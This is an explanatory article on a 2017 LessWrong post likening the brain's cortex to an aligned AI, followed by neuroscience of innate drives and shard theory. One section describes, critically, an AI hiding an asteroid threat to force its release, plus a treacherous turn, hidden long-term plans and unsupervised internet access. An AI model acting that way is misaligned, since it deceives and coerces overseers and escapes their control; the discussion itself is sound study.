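# "The AI Alignment Problem Has Already Been Solved(?) Once": evolution and the brain as an example of alignment

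## The 2017 post and its argument

AI alignment is the work of making a capable system pursue the goals that its maker or overseer intends. It looks hardest when the system is more capable than its overseers, because they can no longer check its plans themselves. On 22 April 2017, a pseudonymous writer called SquirrelInHell suggested that something like this problem had already been solved in the human brain. In this account, the cortex is a powerful planner that evolved under the control of an older and weaker brain and still roughly serves it. The post, "The AI Alignment Problem Has Already Been Solved(?) Once", appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, as a cross-post from SquirrelInHell's own blog.

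SquirrelInHell warned readers that many of the post's conclusions were probably flawed, and wrote it after another user tried to tackle the AI control problem alone in an hour. The post is short and cites no neuroscience, so that background has to come from other sources.

### Fitness, drives and rewards

Natural selection filters organisms by genetic fitness, which means success in passing on genes, but an animal's brain doesn't need to represent fitness. The genome specifies innate drives (wants and reactions such as hunger or a fear of heights) and the conditions for reward, a signal that strengthens whatever thoughts or actions led to it. Rewarding reproduction alone would not work. According to *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, an animal that had to learn from such a signal would die or fail to mate before it learned what to do. Evolution instead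 built in rewards for intermediate things such as food, warmth, play, exploration and social bonds. These rewards differ by species, and beavers may well get one for picking up sticks.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, divides the brain by whether a part learns its content within a lifetime. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, his Learning Subsystem is the more than 90% of the brain that starts out empty and "learns from scratch", including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is his Steering Subsystem, which supplies the drives and rewards. SquirrelInHell divided the brain more loosely, into the cerebral cortex and a "monkey brain" that was there before it.

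### From tool to trusted agent

According to SquirrelInHell, the monkey brain could already learn and act before the cortex developed, and it had motives, such as the sexual drive, that led to outcomes good for fitness. The cortex grew as an extension of this older brain, probably to handle social and strategic problems too complicated for it, and eventually far surpassed it in planning and self-awareness.

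The newer cortex stayed aligned with the monkey brain because selection acts on whole organisms. A cleverer cortex could spread only if the animal carrying it did better, and the monkey brain's motives drove that animal. SquirrelInHell concludes that selection could favour more capability only if the cortex served those motives, so the cortex had to become better aligned as it became more able.

SquirrelInHell then uses terms from AI safety to describe how the monkey brain loosened its control over the cortex. At first the cortex resembled a "tool AI", software that performs the tasks it is given and has no goals of its own. The monkey brain set the tasks, limited the actions the cortex could suggest, and used it sparingly, much as people might consult an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Such tight control wasted much of the cortex's usefulness, so the monkey brain began to let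 it act on some plans that the monkey brain could not understand, because such plans had tended to turn out well. SquirrelInHell identifies this concession with willpower. The post compares it to signing a blank cheque, and compares akrasia, the failure to do what one judges best, to refusing to sign. On this view, when someone resolves to write an essay but watches television instead, the cortex is capable of the task but the monkey brain has withheld permission.

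Such a concession needed better controls than supervision, and SquirrelInHell supposes that evolution found them in mechanisms that address the prefrontal cortex "in its own language". For example, the monkey brain fears death, and conscious reasoning extends that fear into the far future and concludes in abstract terms that death is bad. An AI whose own reasoning includes its overseer's aversions needs less supervision. SquirrelInHell therefore claims that people, or at least their reasoning cortices, are already aligned AIs. Their alignment is imperfect, but good enough for the monkey brain to let them part of the way out of the box (the usual metaphor for the restrictions makers use to keep an AI from acting on the world).

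One commenter restated the story without the metaphors of trust and concessions. The commenter argued that if deliberate reasoning had appeared all at once, in command of systems that had long worked without it, it would probably have been a brain defect. More plausibly, it began with a mutant in whom certain cues triggered a little step-by-step reasoning, which gave a slight advantage. Reasoning made life safer, which made it possible to reason more often, and eventually deliberation seemed to be in charge. This version is easier to believe than the original because it requires only ordinary gradual selection. It is still a conjecture, and neither writer offers evidence that the stages occurred.

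The anatomy is weaker. A cortex stacked on a finished older brain resembles Paul MacLean's triune brain theory. In a passage reproduced in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (2022), MacLean compared the human forebrain to three interconnected "biological computers" inherited from reptiles, early mammals and recent mammals. The theory implies that reptiles have no limbic or neocortical regions. It has been discredited, according to *Art therapy and neuroscience* (2024), because reptiles and mammals share the corresponding structures, which differ in size and proportion. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (2024) likewise describes one basic blueprint common to all vertebrates. So a cortex was probably never added to a brain that had nothing like one.

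The claim that survives is that the part of the brain that learns became far more powerful relative to the part that supplies drives, which stayed in place beside it. Byrnes acknowledges that his own two subsystems echo MacLean's model, but he divides the brain by whether a part learns, not by how old it is, so he doesn't need MacLean's layers. SquirrelInHell's point about selection on whole organisms requires only this change in relative power. The story of an early period of strict supervision needs further support, which the post doesn't provide.

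### The gym and the asteroid

SquirrelInHell introduces the idea with two short stories. A person wants to go to the gym and knows that exercise would lengthen their life, but keeps putting it off. The person signs up for a programme that starts in two weeks and requires three visits a week, and pays in advance so that the sunk cost fallacy (reluctance to abandon what one has already paid for) will keep them from backing out. Attendance is now 99% certain.

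In the companion story, a benign superintelligent AI under human control is trying to secure a good future for humanity, but its biased and short-sighted overseers tend to veto whatever it does. So it keeps quiet about an asteroid that will hit Earth in a few months. It prepares the technology to stop the asteroid but withholds it until nobody has time to inspect it. People must then either release the AI or die, which makes its release 99% certain.

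The deliberating cortex corresponds to the AI, and the older brain corresponds to the humans who can veto its plans. Each planner arranges matters so that, by the time the overseer would object, objecting would mean losing too much. The parallel is loose in places, since the gym-goer conceals no fact and could still forfeit the fee, whereas the AI hides a lethal danger and leaves no tolerable alternative. Still, most readers will find the subscription sensible and the asteroid plot alarming, partly because they imagine themselves as the planner in the first case and the overseer in the second.

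Four comparisons with known worries about advanced AI extend the pattern:

| Worry | What the AI does | What people do to themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Treacherous turn | Earns trust, then changes its behaviour once nobody can stop it | Make a productivity system fun, then use the habit to slip in unpleasant work |
| Indispensable AI | Creates complex, unfamiliar situations in which people rely on it for everything | Remove distractions when they want to focus |
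| Hiding behind the strategic horizon | Does what its overseers want while shaping a far future that they cannot predict | Make commitments and plan ahead to protect long-term goals |
| Seeking communication channels | Connects itself to the Internet without supervision | Build technology to communicate directly from the cortex |

Some of these examples fit better than others. Turning chores into a game and then changing the game is a real bait and switch. Clearing a desk is at most a mild form of enforced dependence, and a brain interface is an engineering project that the older brain has no obvious reason to oppose.

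In all four examples, the cortex gets around its overseer, which sits oddly with a title that suggests alignment has been solved. Safety researchers would count the same behavior in an AI as a failure. SquirrelInHell could answer that the manipulation is benign, since the gym-goer's older brain also lives in the healthier body. But as one commenter saw, if friendly systems also deceive their overseers, honesty is no longer a usable sign of friendliness, and the older brain cannot tell whether the cortex is serving it. SquirrelInHell nearly concedes this by remarking that the cortex itself made the judgment "net good for the monkey brain" and that nobody asked the monkey.

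Byrnes has accepted a stronger form of the worry. In the discussion of *Inner alignment in the brain*, a reader objected that a much stronger neocortex could probably trick the subcortex, the older structures beneath it, to get more reward or avoid further correction. Byrnes agreed completely and wrote that, without careful effort, values would lock in once the neocortex became clever enough to undermine the subcortex. The present balance in the human brain may therefore hold only because the neocortex isn't clever enough to upset it.

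### Who the parties are

Several commenters on the 2017 post objected to its cast of characters. One suggested the title "Solving the AI Alignment Problem Has Been Tried Before", on the ground that SquirrelInHell never concludes that the cortex is a success. The same commenter added that evolution did the aligning: it produced the prefrontal cortex and all its dealings with the older brain, and the monkey brain produced none of it. (Others raised the slowness of evolution, the extinction of humanity's direct ancestors and the fragility of values, which bear on what the case could teach about AI.)

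Putting evolution in the designer's place changes the argument, because selection favours whatever raises fitness, and a drive does not always demand that. A cortex that overruled an appetite would spread if doing so benefited the animal's offspring. The claim that capability could grow only by serving the monkey brain's motives therefore holds only so far as those motives match what raises fitness. Another commenter's remark suggests a way to keep both relations, by treating the monkey brain as the first aligned system, with the genes as its overseer, and the cortex as the second. That is tidier, but goals could then diverge both between the genes and the monkey brain and between the monkey brain and the cortex.

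SquirrelInHell also takes for granted that the reader is the cortex. This was an old habit on LessWrong. An earlier post there, *Urges vs. Goals*, distinguishes urges, which are concrete emotional pulls such as that of a steaming cup of cocoa, from goals, which are the things people tell themselves they are aiming at. But one commenter on the 2017 post identified with the urges, and described the deliberating part as a sort of parasite, useful for some purposes but alien enough to need guarding against. In a later LessWrong post, *Are you the rider or the elephant?*, the writer likewise identified with the intuitive "elephant" and saw the reasoning "rider" as at best a helpful adviser.

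In SquirrelInHell's scheme, these are reports from the overseer, and they express more wariness than the word "trust" suggests. Another reader's experience fit the scheme better, because this person could often override an instinct only after a kind of negotiation that included showing respect for the instinct's evolutionary purpose. All of these accounts rely on introspection, and some people in the rider discussion doubted that there were two parties at all. One argued that deliberation is just a procedure run by the intuitive processes, which also determine when it runs.

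### Noble and base motives

Byrnes raised a more basic objection in a comment on the 2017 post. He accepted the contrast between the neocortex and the rest of the brain, though he preferred "subcortex" to "monkey brain", since monkeys have a neocortex too. But he rejected the idea that willpower is the neocortex acting on its own and akrasia is the subcortex overruling it. He thinks that all motives, including noble ones, come from the subcortex, and that willpower and akrasia differ in which thought is rewarded. For example, doing homework may be unpleasant while the thought "I am doing my homework" is attractive, and eating candy is pleasant while the thought "I am eating candy" is unwelcome. On his account, these thoughts compete for attention within the cortex, and the subcortex scores each of them.

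He explained this at length in *(Brainstem, Neocortex) ≠ (Base Motivations, Honorable Motivations)*, and Alexander replied by defending the older distinction. Alexander wrote that stimulants make the noble choice easier for him, while alcohol, tiredness and stress make it harder, as if the two kinds of motive came from different places. He added that human hunger seems to use the same machinery as a lizard's, and that resisting an itch during meditation feels like effort against a signal that will not stop, rather than a search for a better way to describe the plan.

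Byrnes answered that the brainstem rates plans lower if they require mental concentration, especially when a person is tired. Noble projects often require concentration, as does talking oneself into them, so fatigue and stimulants would shift people's choices even if every motive had the same source. An itch is special because the brainstem forces attention onto it. He asked Alexander to imagine an itch that, when scratched, makes the whole body hurt for 30 seconds. Resisting the urge to scratch would take willpower in the same way, even though no noble motive is involved.

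That last example is the most telling in the exchange, because the evidence from drugs and tiredness fits both accounts. Byrnes also offered a reason why the distinction feels so natural. He argued that the wish for respect from people one admires is as much an animal instinct as hunger, but people gladly blame the brainstem for a binge and would be insulted to hear that it was behind their finest moments. Alexander has kept some doubts about his own side. In the later essay *Willpower, Human and Machine*, he sketches a story in which "I" am the mind's planning module, fighting lower-level instincts, and adds that he does not know how true it is.

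If Byrnes is right, SquirrelInHell is wrong to describe the older brain as holding in check a cortex with rival goals. The gym subscription would instead come from a conflict between two motives, both produced by the older brain's rewards. Those rewards would then have to apply even to abstract thoughts such as "I will have exercised" or "the people I respect would approve".

Circuits that the genome lays down can respond to fairly simple things. Asterisk gives the example of the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system that picks up motion, faces and threats. But the thought that dying decades from now is bad depends on concepts the brain learns after birth, in neurons that no genome could pick out beforehand. SquirrelInHell's 2017 post does not explain how an inherited fear gets attached to that thought, beyond the phrase about the cortex's "own language". This is a case of what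 cognitive scientists call the symbol grounding problem. Byrnes had no full answer either. He told Alexander that he had yet to see a satisfying account of how social instincts fit with reward learning, and that he had only "vague ideas" of his own.

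## How inborn drives could attach to learned concepts

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who later debated willpower with Byrnes, encountered the same gap in 2017 through predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by predicting its own sensory input. His review of *Surfing Uncertainty*, by the philosopher Andy Clark, describes two streams of signals that meet at every level of processing. Sense data move up from the eyes and ears, and predictions move down from what the person already believes. Each level weighs the two by how precise they seem and sends an alarm upward only if it cannot reconcile them. Movement works in much the same way. To lift an arm, the brain predicts very strongly that the arm is up, and the muscles make the prediction true.

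Such a brain could begin with very little knowledge. Clark discusses "hyperpriors", which are basic assumptions such as that objects persist when out of sight, or that sights and sounds come from the same world. Some of these may be innate, but he thinks the brain could learn them if it had to. Alexander adds that people blind from birth who gained sight through a new treatment did not automatically connect how a shape looks with how it feels, which suggests that the link is learned.

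The theory has more trouble explaining desire. A system that only reduces surprise has no obvious reason to prefer a full stomach to an empty one, and genes cannot specify "food" in a model the brain has not yet built. Alexander discussed this difficulty in *OT84* (2017), an open thread on his blog Slate Star Codex. He wrote that some animals seem to fear snakes innately, or to learn that fear unusually easily, so genes must have some way of linking fear to the concept "snake". Yet kittens raised in surroundings without horizontal lines could not see such lines as adults. Alexander knew that a bias towards learning a concept differs from having it at birth, but he still found it odd that "snake" could be fixed firmly enough to affect behaviour when an animal might never acquire something as elementary as a horizontal line.

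Evolution relies on inborn drives rather than on fitness itself, but the difficulty remains. A drive is useful only if it responds to the right things, and a brain that learns its concepts does not represent those things in locations fixed in advance.

### Rita's remark

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, who hurts a listener by saying something about politics that implies the listener is stupid. Byrnes attributes the hurt to an innate drive to feel liked or admired. He argues that children crave admiration very early, even when it gains them nothing. He would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. The craving varies greatly between people, as sensitivity to pain does, and some psychopaths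 seem to lack it.

He expects to find the circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem, because a group of neurons in the hypothalamus appears to control hunger in this way. When the body is short of food, these neurons produce the feeling of hunger and begin to reward the cortex for getting food. They also reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain.

Unlike hunger, the hurt caused by Rita's remark has no simple trigger. In the listener's brain, the remark is a pattern of activity in the world-model, the learned store of concepts and predictions, which Byrnes describes as huge and unlabelled. The listener learned about Rita, politics, grammar and veiled insults after birth. Byrnes wrote in *Inner alignment in the brain* that the cortex represents each learned pattern with an essentially random set of neurons. The genome therefore cannot specify a connection from "Rita thinks I'm stupid"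 to the circuit for hurt, because nothing in it indicates where that thought will be.

Learning alone does not explain how the brain connects an inborn drive to a learned concept, because a learning process needs a signal that indicates when its answer is right. For the brain to learn that a remark is an insult, some circuit must register that an insult has just occurred, and only the world-model has enough information to do so. Explaining the connection by learning therefore assumes the link it was meant to explain. In *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner takes the same difficulty as strong evidence that genes hardcode only relatively simple machinery.

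### Detectors that train predictors

Chocolate illustrates Byrnes's solution. Nerves from the taste buds appear to branch, one to the cortex and another to the older circuits, so genes can connect sweetness directly to pleasure. The concept of chocolate is learned and has no such connection. But eating chocolate produces a sweet taste, and the cortex can learn to predict that taste from the sight of the bar.

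Byrnes calls a predictor trained in this way a Thought Assessor. It takes in activity from the world-model and sends one output to the Steering Subsystem, along a line whose meaning the genome has fixed. One line might mean "sweetness is coming" and another "time to cringe". An innate detector later supplies the correct answer. If the event happened and the Assessor's output was low, its synapses change so that similar activity produces a higher output next time. The genome specifies the detector and the line, and can leave everything between them to learning.

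Byrnes's fullest example is imprinting in goslings, which attach to a conspicuous object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching and follow it from then on. The object is almost always their mother, but a gosling that has lost her may imprint on a boot or a box. Byrnes supposes that a simple image processor in the bird's midbrain, the optic tectum, detects anything that looks roughly like a mother. When it detects something during those hours, it sends a training signal to a Thought Assessor for "mommy", which adjusts until whatever the gosling is seeing produces a high output. After the window closes, the training signal stops permanently and the Assessor no longer changes.

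From then on, the gosling has a recogniser for one particular goose, and the recogniser's output goes where inherited circuits can use it. These circuits can reward the gosling for looking at its mother, staying close to her, and planning to get close. The inborn detector is so crude that it accepts a boot as the mother, but the timing makes up for this, because the large moving thing in front of a day-old gosling is nearly always its mother.

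Unlike imprinting, which happens once, a small child's fear of strangers has to be revised for each person. Byrnes assumes that the brainstem can detect an adult from sight, sound and smell, but not whether the adult is familiar, and that this detection causes fear by default. The fear subsides if the Thought Assessors are predicting safety or affection. When a stranger first appears, the Assessors predict nothing in particular, so the child is frightened, and the Assessors learn to predict fright at the sight of this person. If the stranger then stays, plays and brings out a new toy, another circuit registers that nothing bad has happened, the child relaxes, and the Assessors update again. At the next visit they predict a relaxed, playful time, and the fear is not triggered. The brainstem does not need to identify individuals, because the world-model distinguishes between them and the Assessors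 attach a prediction to each one.

Byrnes calls both accounts practice with the algorithms. He thinks the account about geese is plausible, though he has not read deeply on imprinting, and he does not feel strongly that the account about strangers describes real children.

Sexual attraction is a harder case for the detector because no sense organ detects an attractive person the way taste buds unambiguously detect salt. In 2025, Byrnes hypothesized that innate circuits first make a rough estimate from sights, sounds, smells and touch, and that this estimate then trains the predictor. The predictor would also learn any mistakes in the estimate.

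### How the model changed

Byrnes reached this version after several attempts. In 2019 he listed seven ways people could share instincts even though the cortex learns its content. Some needed no special link. For example, people everywhere may form similar ideas about plants and animals because they have the same learning algorithm and see the same kinds of living things, and they learn about fire from one another. The list also included direct wiring for sweetness, training by the older brain for chocolate, and time windows for imprinting. He placed many of the innate circuits in the amygdala, but later corrected this to the hypothalamus and brainstem.

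Byrnes illustrated his 2020 model with spiders. The superior colliculus, an innate visual system in the midbrain, detects a black scuttling thing, and the person turns, flinches and feels their heart speed up. Meanwhile the cortex perceives a spider, registers the body's reaction and learns that spiders are scary. Later, merely imagining a spider can make the heart race. Adam Marblestone's Asterisk essay, which takes up Byrnes's model, also discusses this innate visual system.

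That last step was the hard one to explain. Byrnes's first idea was that a cortex which predicts stress hormones will end up releasing them, much as predictive processing says that predicting an arm movement causes it. He rejected this because the cortex could predict the hormones just as well by expecting the midbrain to release them. Similarly, someone who expects a friend to lift their limp arm predicts the movement correctly without making it. He then proposed that the older brain rewards the cortex whenever the older brain calls for a reaction and finds it already under way. In June 2021 he added a note to the post saying that this was wrong too, and that he thought he had got it right on the third try.

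The later design trains each Assessor with its own error signal. This is more informative than a reward, which indicates that something went well but not which of the brain's many outputs should have been higher. Byrnes also changed the role of the cortex's output, which could directly cause a hormone change in his 2020 version. It is now a recommendation to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which may or may not act on it.

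### Borrowed feelings

Chocolate, mothers and spiders all have some outward sign that a crude detector can pick up, but unfairness does not. In 2019 Byrnes imagined a child who gets one cookie while Alice gets two. The child's cortex has a concept of cookies but no inborn notion of unfairness, and the older circuits that could produce indignation have no information about cookies. He considered whether detectors for faces and voices might provide the training signal, but dropped the idea because, as far as he knew, people who are both deaf and blind have the normal range of social emotions.

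His answer is what he now calls a transient empathetic simulation. One Thought Assessor learns from experience to predict when a person is about to cringe, and a punch in the stomach reliably makes them cringe. The pattern for "his stomach is getting punched" differs from the pattern for "my stomach is getting punched", but the two presumably overlap. Watching someone else get punched should therefore make the same Thought Assessor send a weaker cringe signal. This gives the Steering Subsystem a usable sign that another person is feeling something.

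An innate circuit could combine that sign with the observer's own state, how much the observer likes the other person, and cues that a human being is present. For example, a circuit that issues a negative reward when someone else is happy and the observer is not would produce a crude form of envy, and one that rewards the observer for a rival's misery would produce schadenfreude. Anger can also grow when its target seems happy and calm. Byrnes distinguishes these reactions from ordinary empathy, which lasts longer and often takes effort. He suggests that during it, the feeling picked up from the other person becomes strong enough to replace the observer's own, so that the other person's pain hurts the observer, who wants to relieve it or get away from it. Compassion fatigue would be an example of wanting to get away.

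Rita's contempt could affect the listener in the same way. The listener understands the remark and briefly, involuntarily simulates what Rita feels. A circuit for the drive to be liked then reacts to that simulated feeling, so genes don't have to encode anything about Rita or politics.

In the 2020 post, Byrnes supposed that the older brain could recognise a real prediction by its strength, since memory, imagination and empathy all produce weak versions. He did not know how it could tell these three apart, and wondered whether it can. A circuit that reacts to a strong prediction of low reward alternating with a weak prediction of high reward would produce jealousy if the weak signal came from another person's good fortune, loss aversion if it came from a memory, and the annoyance of having missed out if it came from imagining what might have been. This is ingenious, but the theory will be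 hard to disprove if confusion between signals can be counted as a feature.

Byrnes called the 2019 form of the idea "wild speculation". His later case for it rests partly on introspection, because he feels proudest when he imagines a friend being impressed, and partly on elimination, because he can think of no other way to build most social instincts if the rest of his model is right. That second argument depends on the claim that the cortex learns its content from scratch, and Byrnes admits that someone could treat the puzzle of social instincts as a reason to reject that claim. In a March 2025 revision he reported good progress, pointing to his later *Neuroscience of human social instincts: a sketch*, and thought he was converging on a first worked-out example, the drive to feel liked or admired.

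### Evidence for the detectors

Newborn babies provide some of the best evidence that crude detectors exist. The psychologist Mark Johnson reported that newborns were as interested in three blobs placed like eyes and a mouth as in pictures of real faces, and preferred both to other patterns. A few months later, babies preferred the real faces. Johnson's two-process theory holds that a circuit beneath the cortex detects anything with this layout and directs attention to it, while the cortex gradually learns what faces look like. Work on imprinting in chicks supports a similar combination of a simple detector, a learning system and a time window.

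These findings fit the first half of Byrnes's mechanism better than the second. A baby that stares at three blobs is responding to something cruder than the concept of a face, and the later shift in preference suggests that a learned system takes over. Neither result shows that the detector trains a predictor that sends its output back through a fixed connection.

For snakes, the evidence points to prepared learning. *What's Innate?*, a discussion of a review by Vanessa LoBue, David Rakison and Judy DeLoache, describes experiments on rhesus monkeys that grew up in a laboratory and had never seen a snake. After watching another monkey panic near either a snake or a flower, they learned to fear snakes but not flowers. Something they inherited made the fear of snakes much easier to learn, so they did not need to be born with it. The inherited part could be a detector in the midbrain or a bias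 in the cortex.

Studying people with blindsight helps to distinguish the two visual systems. Damage to the visual cortex has removed their conscious sight, yet some can still identify facial expressions. Byrnes expects that they would also react to snakes and spiders, but he could find no good test that used moving ones. If he is right, Alexander's examples of the snakes and the kittens are compatible, because an animal could inherit a crude snake detector in the midbrain while its visual cortex still had to learn about horizontal lines from what it saw.

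### What the cortex might already contain

The rival answer is that the cortex has more inborn content than Byrnes allows, so some drives could attach to concepts that do not have to be learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* describes the older form of this dispute. People normally acquire separate bodies of knowledge on subjects such as number, language and morality, and which of these are innate is an open question. Both sides accept that genes and experience matter, but they disagree about how much specific structure the learner starts with.

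Byrnes's position comes from a 1970s proposal by the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. On this view, the neocortex consists of about 150,000 copies of a small module, all running roughly the same algorithm, and a region's inputs determine what it does. As evidence, Byrnes cites people who recover after losing part of the cortex early in infancy, which means other tissue must be able to take over. After reading the case for the theory in *Rethinking Innateness* and the case against it in Steven Pinker's *The Blank Slate*, he judged it probably right but not proven. One reader objected that regions that look alike under a microscope could still compute differently because of small physical differences that nobody has thought to measure. Byrnes replied that regions with truly different jobs should have come to look different over millions of years.

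His theory also allows for some inheritance. Genes set properties such as the density of certain neurons and a rough wiring diagram between regions. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that new concepts tend to appear in the same brain areas in different animals, and others have suggested that the genome can therefore encode a rough prediction of where a concept will form. This weakens the claim that learned concepts have no predetermined place, but doesn't overturn it, because predicting the region doesn't identify the neurons. A rough prediction is still useful because a Thought Assessor can start out connected to the right region and learn the rest. Byrnes's gosling model does this by connecting its Assessor to visual inputs.

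Skills that newborn animals show immediately are harder to classify as innate or learned. A reader of Byrnes's series gave the example of the Virginia opossum, which is born after 11 to 13 days of gestation, climbs into its mother's pouch and latches onto a teat. The reader doubted that this behaviour was either purely a product of the hypothalamus and brainstem or learned from scratch. Byrnes watched videos of newborn mice suckling and thought he could probably write a short program that did as well, though he granted that this was not very scientific. The reader's more serious complaint was that a model with both innate and learning parts can explain behaviour anywhere between fully innate and fully learned. Testing such a model requires specifying in advance which part is responsible, as Byrnes does in his expectation about blindsight.

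### When the concepts move

A Thought Assessor takes its input from a world-model that keeps changing, even after the gosling's Assessor stops learning at about 16 hours. If the neurons that responded to its mother later come to respond to something else, the frozen Assessor will still treat their activity as a sign of her. This is less likely in areas for early sensory processing, which Byrnes notes largely stop changing at a young age, while those for abstract concepts never fully do. An Assessor that relied on early visual areas could probably recognise a particular goose for years.

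A drive that responds to insults cannot rely on such areas, so its Assessor has to keep learning. Continued training keeps it up to date with the world-model, but also lets experience change what the drive responds to. Exposure therapy uses this to teach people to stay calm around spiders. Continued learning also causes a problem when the Steering Subsystem defers to a prediction, as it does when a child expects a visitor to be friendly. While it defers, the prediction is in effect checked against itself, so a confident mistake will last until another circuit provides a contrary signal.

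Social drives are the most exposed to later learning, because so much of what triggers them is learned. If the listener discovers that Rita teases everyone she is fond of, the simulated contempt disappears and so does the hurt. If the listener comes to despise Rita, the remark may also stop hurting, even though her contempt is real. The circuit that produces the hurt cannot distinguish correcting a misunderstanding, as in the first case, from no longer caring about Rita's opinion, as in the second.

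## Shard theory: values learned from simple rewards

Byrnes looked for ways to connect inborn drives to learned concepts. In July 2022, Alex Turner considered the same problem and concluded that genes mostly do not connect the two. He and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, went on to develop shard theory, which explains human values as the product of simple inborn rewards and a great deal of learning.

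### The genome argument

Turner starts by imagining programmers who want an AI to value trees and expect it to learn roughly the human concept of a tree. They might try to write code that finds this concept in the network, counts the trees the AI believes exist, and makes that number its goal. But they would have to write the code before training, when nobody knows which circuits will encode the concept or how.

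In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner argues that genes face the same obstacle. Like Byrnes, he thinks the cortex probably starts with random connections and that learning determines where each concept ends up. Even the broad area that processes language varies between people. Genes therefore cannot specify a circuit that detects the thought of death and produces fear.

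If this is right, genes could not directly detect that someone is thinking about family, seeking power or cheating on a partner, or that another person has higher status. They could not detect a sunk cost either, although SquirrelInHell's gym-goer relied on the sunk cost fallacy. Genes could still build detectors that rely on the senses. For example, cells in the retina are in predictable places, so genes could connect them to a detector for cute faces that releases reward.

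An inherited circuit could still connect to the concept of a person if learning put that concept in much the same relative position in every brain. Turner thinks such a circuit probably doesn't exist, because people blind from birth develop very different functional areas. He argues that the circuit would connect to the wrong place in their brains, and they would lose whatever concern for others it normally produces.

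That reply addresses the idea that genes find a concept at a fixed location in the brain, but genes could also find a concept by example. One reader imagined a genome that encodes a few compressed pictures of trees, which are later used to find the neuron that responds to them most strongly. Turner conceded that evolution might do something like this. He first put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at 4%, then raised it to 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He later lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s argument that a chick's apparently innate pecking develops from movements it makes inside the egg.

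Byrnes's Thought Assessors suggest that 3% is too low, at least for indirect access. A critical review of Turner's post makes a similar point, with the example that merely thinking about an armed, dangerous-looking person can set off fear. Turner replied that he knew of no evidence to justify confidence in such access to abstract concepts. His argument shows that genes need an indirect method, but it doesn't settle how much they can achieve with one.

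### From juice to a want

Pope and Turner set out their positive theory in the September 2022 essay *The shard theory of human values*. They assume that most brain circuits learn their content from scratch, and that the brain learns both by predicting its input and by reinforcement. Genes add only crude reward circuits. According to CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, values are influences on decisions, built up by reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. Pope and Turner call these influences shards.

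The main example, also used in the later review *Shard theory*, is a baby who enjoys juice. Sugar on the tongue triggers an inborn reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and movements that came just before, a process called credit assignment. If the baby had seen the pouch and grabbed it, the baby becomes more likely to grab a pouch when it sees one, though at this stage the behavior is little more than a reflex.

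But the pouch is sometimes out of reach. A baby who moves around and finds the pouch still gets the sugar, so the reward also strengthens searching. As the baby's world-model improves, it begins to represent where the juice might be when it is out of sight. Plans that use this knowledge lead to sugar more often than blind searching does, so the reward strengthens them too. Eventually the child favours any plan it expects to end in juice, including plans it has never tried.

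At that point the child has a lasting desire for juice. The genes supplied only a response to sugar, and Turner points out that a child who had tasted sugar only in chocolate would have learned to like chocolate instead. Seeing the juice pouch activates the desire, but at other times it may have no influence. When several shards are active, Pope and Turner describe them as "bidding" for and against plans, so the child's behavior reflects a compromise among them.

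Shard theory explains social values in the same way. In CHAI's example, a friend's smile activates the reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke or spend time together. If this happens often enough, it produces a friendship shard.

The review finds that shard theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, a well-studied kind of learning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less local. For example, someone who reads about tooth decay and gives up juice that afternoon has changed what they want without tasting juice again. Shard theory could attribute the change to a competing shard for health, but it would then need to explain how reading gave that shard so much influence over the decision to drink juice.

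### Rewards within one lifetime

Pope and Turner's shard theory concerns one person's reward system and the values that person ends up with. SquirrelInHell's story, by contrast, covers millions of years, and its critics argued over whether evolution or the monkey brain had done the aligning. AXRP (2023), a podcast interview with Pope, introduces shard theory as a perspective on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. In both, a signal repeatedly adjusts a single network. Natural selection instead filters genomes, which is one reason Pope rejects evolution as an analogy for AI training.

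In this view, most people are misaligned with their own reward systems, and Turner is glad that they are. An agent that cared only about reward would want to stimulate its reward circuits directly (wireheading). Most people don't want to do this, and almost everyone cares about other people. People also tend to keep their values when their understanding of the world changes. For example, someone who learns that animals are made of cells can still love a dog.

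Turner's genome argument implies that no inborn detector for such thoughts could be responsible. He infers that fairly simple machinery reliably leads people to care about things in the world, and that AI researchers should find out how. He would consider it equally important if evolution had found a way to locate learned concepts that engineers could copy. It would be disappointing if evolution had a method that engineers could not use.

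Byrnes's account of willpower helps explain why a brain can learn from reward without pursuing it. In his account, whether someone takes cocaine depends on whether the thought of it appeals to them now, not directly on how much reward the drug would bring. This makes Turner's observation less surprising but also less reassuring, because few people have ever directly controlled their reward circuits, and addiction suggests that some would change their minds after doing so.

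### Heritable values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that Pope and Turner had revived the "blank slate", the idea that almost everything in the mind comes from experience. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he cites a meta-analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs. Average heritability, the share of the differences between people that genetic differences explain, was 0.49. The family environment that siblings share typically made a negligible difference. Even abstract political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable.

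Miller also argued that heritability changes with age in the opposite direction from what shard theory predicts. If genes set up a few rewards before birth and experience then drove development, heritability should fall as people grow up. Instead, it rises for many behavioural traits, most famously general intelligence.

Byrnes accepts the twin studies and sees no conflict. In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, he suggests that people inherit different reward functions, the rules that determine what their brains find rewarding. Suppose Alice's reward function makes authoritarian ideas appealing to her. If she is sheltered as a child and never hears such ideas, she won't be authoritarian then. As an adult she meets more people and arguments, and is much more likely to come across the ones that suit her. Learning would then make her inherited tendency more visible with age.

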